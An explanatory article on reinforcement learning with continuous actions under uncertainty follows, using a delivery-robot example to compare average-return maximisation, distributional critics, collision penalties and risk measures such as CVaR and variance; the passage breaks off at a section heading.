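# Reinforcement learning with continuous actions and uncertain outcomes

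## Continuous actions, uncertain outcomes and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The agent may be a program that drives a robot, sets the outflow of a chemical tank or adjusts the dose of a drug. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings (where the robot stands, how full the tank is), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Because nobody tells the agent the right actions in advance, it will try some bad ones as it learns.

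The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. As *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) sets it out, the model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. The agent wants a high return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

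G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. If the world is random, the same action in the same state can lead to different returns, so most algorithms try to maximize the expected return. A critic is a function, usually a neural network, that learns from experience to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

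### A robot on a floor that may be wet

A delivery robot must pick one speed a, between 0 and 2, before it sets off down a corridor, without knowing whether the floor is wet. With probability 0.9 the floor is dry and the return is 10a, so faster is better. With probability 0.1 the floor is wet and the return is 10a − 40a². On a wet floor, any speed above 0.5 also causes a collision. The robot makes only one decision, so discounting plays no part.

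| Speed | Return, dry floor | Return, wet floor | Collision if wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | no |
| 0.6 | 6 | −8.4 | yes |
| 1 | 10 | −30 | yes |
| 2 | 20 | −140 | yes |

### When the actions cannot be listed

An agent with four possible actions can compare the critic's estimates and take the action with the highest. It can't do this for every speed between 0 and 2, because there are infinitely many. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) points out that Q-learning, the classic algorithm for finite action sets, needs a maximum over actions both to choose the current action and to score the best one available in the next state. Both become infeasible when actions are continuous. The common remedy is to learn a second function, the actor, which serves as the policy and improves by following the critic's gradient towards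 higher estimates. The actor ends at an action that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall.

Dividing a continuous action range into discrete steps can produce too many possible actions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), which introduced an influential actor-critic algorithm called DDPG, made what is now the standard argument against this approach. An arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and with ten settings per joint it has ten million.

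That answer has since weakened. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) reviews work from 2020 in which uniform grids matched policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, on several tasks. Work from 2022 used just two settings per dimension, scored each dimension separately, and was competitive with SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms for continuous actions. With separate scoring, the arm with three settings per joint needs 21 estimates instead of 2,187. So coarse actions are often good enough, at least on benchmarks. They would work badly for the delivery robot, because the only speed on a grid of 0, 1 and 2 that never causes a collision is 0.

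A finer grid would help, but the robot would still have to generalise from the speeds it has tried to nearby speeds it has not. The theory usually justifies this with a Lipschitz assumption, under which the values of two actions differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between them. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a Q-learning method that relies on this assumption. It covers the space of states and actions with balls and splits them more finely where the agent goes often and the estimated payoff is high.

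The assumption holds for the robot's average return, which never shifts by more than 1 when speed changes by 0.1. It fails for the probability of a collision, which jumps from zero at speed 0.50 to 0.1 at speed 0.51. A robot that has driven at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 without a collision, and extrapolates smoothly, will not predict this jump.

Continuous actions also change the safe action set, which contains the actions in a given state after which the agent can still keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The set becomes a region with a boundary. For the robot it is the interval from 0 to 0.5, and in richer problems the boundary is a curve or surface that moves as the state changes. An action can be unsafe even if it causes no immediate failure. A fast car a metre from a wall has not yet hit it, but can no longer brake in time. An agent with four actions could in principle have each one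 labelled safe or unsafe, but an agent with continuous actions has to infer where the boundary lies, and the most direct way to find it is to try actions on the unsafe side.

### Randomness in the world and ignorance in the agent

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty is the agent's own lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but can look up only the meaning of the word. In reinforcement learning, aleatoric uncertainty comes from random rewards, random transitions and randomness in the policy, while epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*,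 2026).

Even a robot that knew every number in the example could not tell whether the next floor would be wet or dry, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. A real robot would also start without knowing how often the floor is wet, how steeply the return falls with speed, or that the limit is 0.5. After ten trips, there is a 35 per cent chance that it has met no wet floor, in which case its data would be consistent with a floor that is always dry.

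Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty might not matter if the agent has to act anyway, and that Bayesians often argue this. It starts to matter once the agent can decline to act, wait, or act in order to learn something. A robot that doesn't know what the floor is like can find out by trying it at low speed, but the test would teach it nothing if it already knew the odds of each outcome.

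The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the robot has a wetness sensor, it can measure most of what was previously chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in classification, where two overlapping classes become separable once the data include a second feature. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) concludes more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

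In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticize the two terms more harshly. They find that researchers use each term for quantities that can differ, such as defining "epistemic" uncertainty by density, information or variance. They propose starting from the decision and the loss a mistake would cause, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Squared error then gives variance and logarithmic loss gives entropy, so decision-makers with different losses should not expect to share one measure. The terms are still useful for asking whether more data would help, but neither label is enough to establish which quantity a reported number measures.

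### A poor outcome is not the same as a broken limit

On a wet floor, the robot earns −5 and touches nothing at speed 0.5, but at 0.6 it earns −8.4 and hits something. These returns are close together, and they don't show that only the second trip ended in a collision. An action is unsafe if it breaks a limit, whatever it earns, whereas a low return alone means only that the outcome was poor.

Control engineers have long written the objective separately from the limits on states and actions. In the formulation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the next state is f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance. The controller minimises an objective J subject to a separate constraint, g(x, u) ≤ 0. Randomness enters through w, while lack of knowledge is uncertainty about f. Schoellig and colleagues also compare what families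 of methods can guarantee about stability and constraints. For model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy or a critic without a model of f, they list "none intrinsic".

A robot can also cause harm while it is still learning. Suppose it learned by picking speeds at random between 0 and 2. Three quarters of its trips would be faster than 0.5, a tenth of those would meet a wet floor, and it would collide on about 75 trips in every 1,000. It might then settle on a speed of 0.4 and never collide again, but judging it only by this final policy would ignore the earlier collisions. Those collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they may be the whole problem in a corridor with people in it.

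### Early work

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, defined risk as the probability that the agent, following its policy, ever enters an error state, rather than as the customary variance or worst value of the return. For the delivery robot, that probability is 0 up to speed 0.5 and 0.1 above it. Their motivating case was a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure climbs too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate for the same number to include a penalty for an explosion that might kill people. A large negative reward for exploding would generally keep the agent away from danger, but the designer would not know how much risk remained. They therefore maximised return while holding the risk below a chosen threshold, an early example of a limit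 on expected cost.

Their algorithm scores actions by a weighted value minus the risk. It starts with a weight of zero, which gives the most cautious policy, and raises the weight until the risk in some state passes the threshold. They tested it on a six-by-six grid where 21 per cent of moves went astray and the error squares lay along two edges. Reaching a goal earned 1, and entering an error square only ended the run. Every policy there has the same worst outcome, and heading straight for the error squares produces no more variance than heading straight for the goal, so the older measures of risk miss the danger. With the threshold at 0.13, the policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46 and left the risk above the threshold in two squares. The most cautious policy kept every square within the threshold and had an average value of 0.442. That loss in value is small, but a 36-square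 grid is weak evidence of how much would be lost on other problems. They also controlled a tank that feeds a distillation column, after dividing the outflow, a continuous action, into a finite set of settings.

An agent that estimates risk in this way has to visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first published in 2012) addresses this problem for continuous actions. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, starts with a safe but mediocre baseline policy and stores examples of that policy's behavior. A state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored example. In known states the agent repeats the stored action with a little Gaussian noise added, and in unknown states it follows the baseline policy. The algorithm keeps a changed action only if the result is better than expected.

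The method assumes that similar actions in similar states tend to have similar effects, and its risk depends on the width of the noise. If the delivery robot aimed for a speed of 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 16 per cent of its trips would exceed 0.5 and 1.6 per cent would end in a collision. Halving the noise would cut collisions to about 0.2 per cent, but the robot would also learn about new speeds more slowly.

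García and Fernández found the same tension in a simulated car-parking task. The noise setting that earned the most reward led to an average of 78.8 collisions over 500 trials, or roughly one in six. A setting a hundred times smaller produced no collisions but only a slight gain over the baseline, while one ten times larger produced more collisions and less reward. In a further test, they switched off the exploration noise and tripled the random noise in the steering. A policy that had never collided now did so continually, because its safety had depended on the conditions as well as the policy itself.

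García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning to maximise expected return where performance or safety limits matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divided its methods into two groups. Some change the objective by optimising the worst case, trading return against risk, or imposing a constraint. Others keep the objective and change how the agent explores, guiding it with either outside knowledge (demonstrations, a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk.

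The division matters because most methods that change the objective are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of learning and do little about what happens before then. García and Fernández also argued that in dangerous settings no agent can avoid every undesirable state without some outside knowledge, since a random explorer has to enter such a state before it can mark it as bad. Only nine of the thirty methods in the survey's main comparison had been applied to large or continuous action spaces, and just one of those nine changed the objective.

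Researchers hold six views on how an agent should treat uncertainty. The simplest is that it should maximise the average return, letting good and bad outcomes offset each other. The second is that it should judge an action by its worst outcomes, so that a rare hazard such as a wet floor counts for more than its frequency alone would warrant. The third deals more with ignorance than with chance, and has the agent either act cautiously where it has little data or go there deliberately to learn. The fourth is to keep harm separate from the reward and limit the expected amount of harm. The fifth is to check every action before the machine carries it out and change any that fall outside the safe set. The sixth is to start from behaviour already known to be safe and expand it step by step.

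## Maximising the average return

The delivery robot's average return over dry and wet floors is

0.9 × 10a + 0.1 × (10a − 40a²) = 10a − 4a²

The average return peaks at 6.25, at a speed of 1.25. At that speed, the robot earns 12.5 on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it collides and earns −50. At 0.5, the fastest speed that never causes a collision, the average return is 4.

The case for driving at 1.25 is that the robot will make the trip many times. Over 1,000 trips it can expect to earn 6,250, a figure that already accounts for about 100 wet floors, against 4,000 at speed 0.5. The standard deviation of the total at 1.25 is about 590, much less than the gap between the two speeds. Someone who thinks that −50 understates the harm of a collision should lower that reward and still maximise the average return.

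The expected return of an action is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state, so a critic can learn from single steps without waiting for an episode to end. Most research effort has gone into the remaining problem of finding the best average return from limited, noisy data.

### Two policy gradients

An actor has adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. A policy gradient is the direction to change θ to increase the expected return J. There are two main ways to compute it.

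If the actor gives one definite action μ(s) in each state, the chain rule gives

∇J = E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s) ], with the first slope taken at a = μ(s)

The first factor is the critic's slope with respect to the action, and the second is the rate at which the action changes with θ. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) calls this result the deterministic policy gradient theorem. Suppose the actor is a single number, the robot's speed, and the critic is exact. The critic's slope at speed a is 10 − 8a, which is 6 at speed 0.5. With a step size of 0.05, the first update raises the speed to 0.8, the second raises it to 0.98, and later updates bring it closer to 1.25.

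The other gradient needs no slope from a critic. Here the policy is a probability distribution π(a|s), often a Gaussian with a learned mean and spread. The expected return is the integral of π(a|s)Q(s, a) over all actions, and since ∇π = π∇log π,

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ]

The agent tries actions, weights each by its return, and makes the better ones more probable. Over a sequence of steps, the log-probability of the whole path is a sum, and the terms for the environment's transitions drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. The agent therefore doesn't need a model of those transitions. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the rewards and dynamics don't have to be differentiable either. The oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and uses the observed return in place of Q (*A Survey of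 Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula).

The drawback is that estimates from single trips are noisy. Suppose the robot's speed a has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, so that each trip's estimate of the gradient is (a − 0.5)/0.01 times the return. On a dry floor, a trip at 0.6 gives an estimate of +60, and one at 0.4 gives −40. On a wet floor, the same speeds give −84 and +24. Weighted by the probability of each floor, these four estimates average 6, exactly the slope found above, but none of them is close to 6. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return of 4, from every return leaves the mean of the estimates unchanged and more than halves their variance.

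DDPG and its successor TD3 follow the critic's slope, while PPO reweights sampled actions and limits the size of each update (*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)). SAC has a random policy but also uses the slope. It computes each action from random noise ε with a differentiable function, a = f(ε; s), and passes the critic's slope back through that function.

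### One update, step by step

TD3 keeps two critics and stores every transition it has experienced in a replay buffer. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network, called a target network, so that the critics don't chase their own latest estimates. One update, following the equations in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), goes like this:

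1. Draw a batch of stored transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′.
2. Compute the target actor's action in s′ and add a little Gaussian noise, clipped to a fixed range. Call the result a′.
3. Score a′ with both target critics and keep the lower score: y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).
4. Adjust both critics to shrink the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)².
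5. After every second critic update, move the actor's parameters along the slope of the first critic.
6. Move the target networks a small fraction of the way towards the current ones.

If r is 2, γ is 0.9 and the target critics give 10 and 8, then y = 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2. A critic that estimates 7.2 is 2 below this target, so training raises its estimate. The noise in step 2 keeps a narrow spike in a critic's estimates from determining the target, and the delay in step 5 gives the critics' estimates time to stabilise before they are used to update the actor.

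SAC also changes the objective, adding an entropy bonus multiplied by a temperature α. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's actions are. *DAMPER* (2026) writes the actor's loss as α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁, Q₂). For the delivery robot, the best policy under this objective is almost exactly a Gaussian centred on 1.25 with variance α/8, so a temperature of 0.08 gives the speed a standard deviation of 0.1.

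### Exploration noise

A deterministic actor that always followed its own choice would learn nothing about other actions, so DDPG and TD3 add random noise during training, usually Gaussian and drawn afresh at every step. A Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so every interval of speeds has some chance of being tried, however far it is from the actor's choice. This helps learning because no good action is permanently out of reach. But even narrow noise can push the agent past a limit while it learns. Algorithms confine actions to the machine's own range, but the robot's range extends well past 0.5.

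Fresh noise at every step can also be a problem on real hardware. *Exploration in Continuous Control RL* (Raffin, 2026) describes it as effective in simulation but "shaky" and "dangerous for real robots". Physical systems also filter out rapid changes, so much of the jitter never becomes movement. Three methods address this by making the noise persist across steps. One perturbs the policy's parameters once per episode. Another makes the noise a function of the state and redraws that function every few steps. A third uses coloured noise, whose power at frequency f is proportional to f^−β. White noise (β = 0) is uncorrelated between steps, pink noise has β = 1, and red noise (β = 2) drifts slowly.

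Time-correlated noise changes the pattern of unsafe actions more than their number. Suppose the robot reset its speed 100 times along the corridor, aiming for 0.3 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each setting has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5. With independent noise, about 90 per cent of trips exceed the limit at least once, usually briefly. If the robot uses one noise sample for the whole trip, only 2.3 per cent of trips exceed the limit, but they do so throughout. The average number of unsafe steps is the same, so the better choice depends on whether brief or sustained speeding is more harmful.

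Machines with many joints need noise that is adjusted for each joint as well as smooth. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, train simulated humanoids with 61-dimensional actions, and argue that independent noise on every joint restricts the robot's effective movement and disturbs joints that need precision. Their actor learns a weight for each joint's noise, and the weights must average 1, so more noise on one joint means less on the others. In a basketball task, as the ball arrived, the weight rose to about 8 for joints such as the left thumb and fell almost to zero for the legs, torso and right arm. The robot learned to bounce the ball off its torso and achieved a return of about 1,030, against about 500 for a deterministic method.

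### Actors seek out their critics' mistakes

Every learned critic overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others. An actor that follows the critic's gradient uphill moves towards the overestimated ones. Suppose ten speeds are equally good, and the critic's error for each is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The error for the highest-rated speed then averages about +1.5. This overestimate enters the training target for the previous state, and so spreads to earlier states.

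*Stochastic Actor-Critic* derives an upper bound on this overestimation that is proportional to the critic's variance and rises as the actor exploits the critic more fully. Because the actor keeps changing, the targets vary unpredictably even in a deterministic environment.

Using the lower of two critics' scores counters the bias. If the actor maximises the first critic's score and the second critic's errors are independent, the second critic's score for the chosen action is right on average. The lower score can't exceed the second critic's, so on average the target is, if anything, too low. In practice both critics learn from the same data and targets, so their errors are far from independent. Xue and colleagues say that this method often fails in high-dimensional problems, where the actor reaches actions unlike any in the data and the critics wrongly extrapolate high scores for some of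 them.

This pessimism corrects a biased estimate of the average return without changing the objective. Such a correction can also change the objective, though. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* drops the second critic and instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the one-step target. This saves computation, but in a random environment it also steers the agent away from risky actions with a good average return.

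### Learning the whole distribution of returns

The return that follows an action is a random quantity, Z(s, a), and a distributional critic learns its whole distribution. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) ≗ r(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

where ≗ means that the two sides have the same distribution. To build a target, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state and action, shrinks it by γ and shifts it by the reward. For the robot at speed 1.25, the true distribution puts probability 0.9 on 12.5 and 0.1 on −50. A network can't store every possible distribution, and the common designs approximate it in different ways.

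A categorical critic, such as C51, assigns probabilities to fixed values between a chosen minimum and maximum. With values from −60 to 20 in steps of 10, it would put probability 0.1 on −50, 0.675 on 10 and 0.225 on 20. The probability of 12.5 is split between 10 and 20 so that the mean remains 6.25. The critic learns by minimising the cross-entropy between its predicted probabilities and the target probabilities. Returns outside the range are moved to the nearest end, as in the projection formula in *XQCfD* (2026). If the range stopped at −20, the robot's loss of 50 would count as a loss of 20 and the mean would be 9.25. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes the opposite error, where a very wide range leaves the values too far apart. Its critic learns its own range, which matched a fixed range on most tasks and did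 better on some, notably those with humanoids.

A quantile critic fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. Ten quantiles at levels of 5, 15 and so on up to 95 per cent would give the robot one value of −50 and nine of 12.5. The loss for level τ weights errors unequally. At τ = 0.05, a prediction that is too high adds 19 times as much to the loss as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate towards the bottom of the distribution. Truncated quantile critics (TQC) discard the highest estimates, because overestimates there raise the mean most. But if the robot's ten quantiles were already correct, dropping the top one would lower the estimated mean from 6.25 to 5.56.

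The distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) family models the return as a Gaussian, so the critic outputs only a mean Q and a standard deviation σ. The basic loss is (y − Q)²/2σ² + log σ, where y is a sampled target return. Updates to the mean are therefore smaller where σ is large, which slows the growth of overestimates. The later DSAC-T replaces the sampled target with its expected value when it updates the mean. It also trains two critics and uses the one with the lower mean, and it rescales the updates so that the size of the rewards matters less. For the robot at speed 1.25, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 6.25 and standard deviation 18.75. The mean is exact, but the shape is badly wrong. The Gaussian puts 37 per cent of the probability above 12.5, the highest return possible at that speed, and only about 0.1 per cent at −50 or below, where the true figure is 10 per cent.

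That error makes no difference to most of these algorithms, because they use only the mean to choose actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, call this common practice and follow it. FastDSAC and *D2 Actor Critic*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), also train the actor to maximise the mean, although D2 Actor Critic trains its critics on the entire distribution predicted by whichever critic has the lower mean. Even with a perfect distributional critic, the robot would still drive at 1.25. Choosing actions based on the lower tail of the distribution, for example with CVaR, is a different objective.

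Methods that use only the average return sometimes still learn a full distribution, usually because this gives the network a richer and steadier training signal. Some of the benefit may come from the form of the loss alone. Chang and colleagues use HL-Gauss, which turns a single target number into a smoothed histogram and trains the critic by cross-entropy. The critic gives probabilities over bins but doesn't model the distribution of returns, so the spread of its histogram reflects the smoothing rather than the robot's risk.

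### The dispute over Gaussian critics

Categorical critics are now widespread. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two recent algorithms that use them, SimbaV2 and BRC. Xue and colleagues argue for a Gaussian critic instead. They compared a Gaussian critic with a C51 critic on nine high-dimensional tasks, using the same type of actor and the same training set-up for both. The Gaussian version achieved a higher return on all nine, and about twice the return on Balance Hard. Their full algorithm matched or beat its main rival, FastTD3, on most of 35 tasks, and took about 10 per cent more computing time on the tasks they timed. The learned policies then controlled a physical Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, which Xue and colleagues credit partly to randomised simulators.

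In the nine-task comparison, the C51 critic took its range of returns from FastTD3, and in a separate test on the basketball task its score changed substantially with that range. Some of the Gaussian's advantage may therefore come from having no range to tune. That is convenient, but it doesn't show that a bell curve describes returns better than a histogram.

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, found the reverse for an earlier Gaussian critic, and blamed its inability to represent returns with several peaks. Their average scores on five simulated robots, over three runs each, included these:

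| Critic | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, mean only | 6,122 | 12,776 | 5,207 | 4,854 |
| DSAC, Gaussian | 2,013 | 12,974 | 3,443 | 3,297 |
| TQC, truncated quantiles | 6,343 | 13,996 | 5,269 | 5,803 |
| Diffusion bridge | 6,501 | 13,788 | 5,907 | 6,138 |

The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Ding and colleagues tested the original DSAC but no categorical critic, whereas Xue and colleagues built on DSAC-T and trained on batches of 32,768 transitions. The Gaussian's success seems to depend on DSAC-T's refinements and on plentiful data. Learning a distribution doesn't guarantee a gain either, since IQN, another quantile method in the same comparison, scored below plain SAC on all five robots.

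The newest critics use flow or diffusion models, a technique from image generation that turns simple random noise into samples from a complicated distribution through a series of small steps. Ding and colleagues argue that a plain diffusion critic still drifts towards a Gaussian, because errors accumulate with each bootstrapped update and the sum of many independent errors tends towards a Gaussian. Their proof assumes independent errors with zero mean and a discount factor near 1. Their own critic learns the map from a probability level to the matching return, drops the highest estimates as TQC does, and averages the rest for the actor. The flow critic of Chen and colleagues first learns the distribution in many steps, then trains a one-step network to imitate it, so that the actor can follow its slope with less computation. They report an overall gain of more than 10 per cent over earlier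 methods on tasks that begin from recorded data.

A plain squared-error critic can still be enough. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn small corrections to a fixed, already competent policy. On two difficult tasks, a critic that predicted only the mean return learned at least as fast as C51, quantile and truncated-quantile critics. The corrections mostly shifted the average return, so there was little else for a distribution to capture. The setting is narrow, but the result fits the general pattern that when an agent acts only on the mean, learning a distribution is worthwhile only if it improves the mean.

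### Danger as a low reward

A better learning algorithm can't make up for a badly chosen reward. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) compared DDPG, TD3 and SAC at controlling the polarisation of a target for physics experiments. All three reached similar rewards, and the paper concluded that the choice among them mattered less than the design of the environment and the reward. On the standard view, safety requirements should also be built into the reward.

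Suppose the designer subtracts an extra penalty P for each collision. Above speed 0.5, the average return becomes 10a − 4a² − 0.1P, which still peaks at 1.25. The best speed therefore stays at 1.25 if the penalty is below 22.5, and drops to 0.5 if it is above 22.5. If the floor were wet only once in 100 trips, the threshold would be 1,350. A penalty of 100 would therefore slow the robot to 0.5 in the first corridor but leave it driving at full speed in the drier one.

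Critics take this as proof that penalties need tuning for every problem. Defenders reply that the robot is right both times, provided that the harm of a collision really is 100. In the drier corridor, slowing from 2 to 0.5 would give up 13.5 per trip to avoid an expected loss of 1. Anyone who still wants the robot to slow down puts the harm above 100 and should raise the penalty. The same reply applies to the complaint that rare disasters barely change an average. A disaster with probability 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average by 0.1, which is the right amount if the harm is 1,000. The average can also account for the loss of the robot. If a collision ended its service with 1,000 trips to come, each worth 4, the lost reward of 4,000 would make 0.5 the best speed without any added penalty.

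*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) supports the reply with a proof that, for agents with an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe to any tolerance the designer chooses. But the proof doesn't show how to find that policy or how large the penalty must be. *CSPO* (2026) points out that penalty methods often need large coefficients, which vary between problems and can make gradients noisier and behaviour too cautious. In the earlier example, a penalty of 100 changes the gradient estimate for a trip at 0.6 on a wet floor from −84 to −1,084.

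A sudden penalty is also hard to avoid by following the slope of the average return. On either side of 0.5, the slope for the robot is 10 − 8a whatever the size of the penalty, so an actor that followed it exactly would cross the limit and settle at 1.25. Noise and the smoothness of neural networks make the jump more gradual. With P = 100 and noise of 0.1, an actor that reweights sampled speeds and starts at 0.5 would slow to about 0.32. If it started at 1.25, it would almost never sample a speed below 0.5, so it would stay at 1.25.

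The defence is logically sound, but it assumes that someone can put a number on the harm and that the agent will learn how often the harm occurs. Geibel and Wysotzki doubted the first assumption when the harm was a fatal explosion. The second assumption fails for rare events. If a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening on each trip, there is a 61 per cent chance that it has not happened after 5,000 trips, in which case the critic has no data from which to learn its effect on the return.

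## Judging actions by their worst outcomes

The delivery robot earns its best average return at a speed of 1.25, but at that speed it loses 50 on every wet floor. Over a thousand trips, its gains on dry floors more than make up for these losses. They may not if the robot makes only two trips, or if its owner can't tolerate a single loss of that size. For such cases, many researchers want the agent to optimise the lower tail of its return distribution, which contains the worst outcomes.

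The simplest rule is to judge each action only by its worst outcome. Under this rule, the robot would drive at 0.125 and earn 0.625 on a wet floor, the highest return that any speed can guarantee. Its average return would fall from 6.25 to 1.19. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) warn in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* that this rule can make policies overly pessimistic. It also cannot rank policies when they all have the same worst outcome, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid. Most recent work therefore averages over a range of bad outcomes.

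### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give two equivalent formulas for the CVaR of a return G:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β dβ = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − G, 0)] }

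VaR_β, the value at risk, is the β-quantile of the return. The first formula averages the quantiles below α. The second penalizes every shortfall below a threshold y, and the best threshold is the α-quantile.

For the robot, if α is at least 0.1, the worst fraction contains all the wet floors, which have probability 0.1, and enough dry ones to make up the rest:

CVaR = [0.1(10a − 40a²) + (α − 0.1)10a] / α = 10a − (4/α)a²

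This peaks at a speed of 1.25α.

| α | Best speed | Average return | Return on a wet floor | Collision if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 6.25 | −50 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 4.69 | −9.4 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | −5 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.19 | 0.625 | no |

At α = 0.2, the robot never loses anything, but its average return is 64 per cent below the best possible. Below α = 0.1, the worst fraction of outcomes all occur on wet floors, so the best speed stays at 0.125.

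CVaR depends only on returns. At α = 0.5 the robot collides on every wet floor, and it stops colliding at α = 0.4 only because low returns and collisions happen to coincide in this example. Someone who wants to rule out collisions would have to know in advance which α achieves this.

### Caution as distrust of the probabilities

If the floor were wet with probability p, the robot's average return would be 10a − 40pa². This equals the CVaR above when p = 0.1/α. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises its average return assuming half of all floors are wet.

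The equivalence holds in general. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, state it as a "dual" formula, in which CVaR is the lowest average return that can be produced by reweighting the outcomes, as long as no outcome's probability is multiplied by more than 1/α and the new probabilities add up to 1. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, give a similar formula for all coherent risk measures, a family that includes CVaR. Each measure has its own set of permitted reweightings.

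The case for maximising the average reward depends on how well the owner knows the risk. If the owner knows that one floor in ten is wet and has set the penalty for harm correctly, driving at 0.25 gives up an average reward of 4 per trip. If the one-in-ten figure is a guess from a handful of trips, the lower speed protects against the guess being too low. If half the floors turned out to be wet, a robot driving at 1.25 would lose 18.75 per trip on average, while one driving at 0.25 would still gain 1.25.

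The hedge has two limits. At α = 0.1, a disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance counts as at most a 1-in-1,000 chance, so protection against very rare events requires a very small α. Reweighting also multiplies probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of zero. If the robot's data contain no wet floors, no choice of α will make it slow down for them.

### Variance and exponential penalties

An older approach subtracts a multiple β of the variance from the average return. The variance of the robot's return is 144a⁴, and a β of about 0.89 gives the same speed as CVaR at α = 0.2. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, prefer this measure for manufacturing, where engineers care about consistency and already think in terms of process variability.

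Variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. At speed 0.25, the robot earns 2.5 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, so it never does worse than standing still. Yet with β above 4, the penalised score at 0.25 is negative, so a robot choosing between that speed and standing still would stand still. CVaR can't produce this result because it is a coherent risk measure. If one action does at least as well as another in every outcome, a coherent risk measure never ranks it lower.

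The entropic or exponential measure is −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)], where a larger λ means more caution. It also reweights outcomes, but without a cap. When λ is about 0.88, the robot again drives at speed 0.25, where a wet floor gets a weight of 50 per cent. At speed 0.5, where a wet floor does more damage, the weight would be 99.9 per cent. The measure has its own Bellman equation, which makes it convenient for problems with many steps. Panda and colleagues object that λ has no direct interpretation in terms of variance, and that values can grow exponentially with λ and cause numerical problems. It is also harder to explain λ than α to a robot's owner.

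### Risk from the start, or risk at every step

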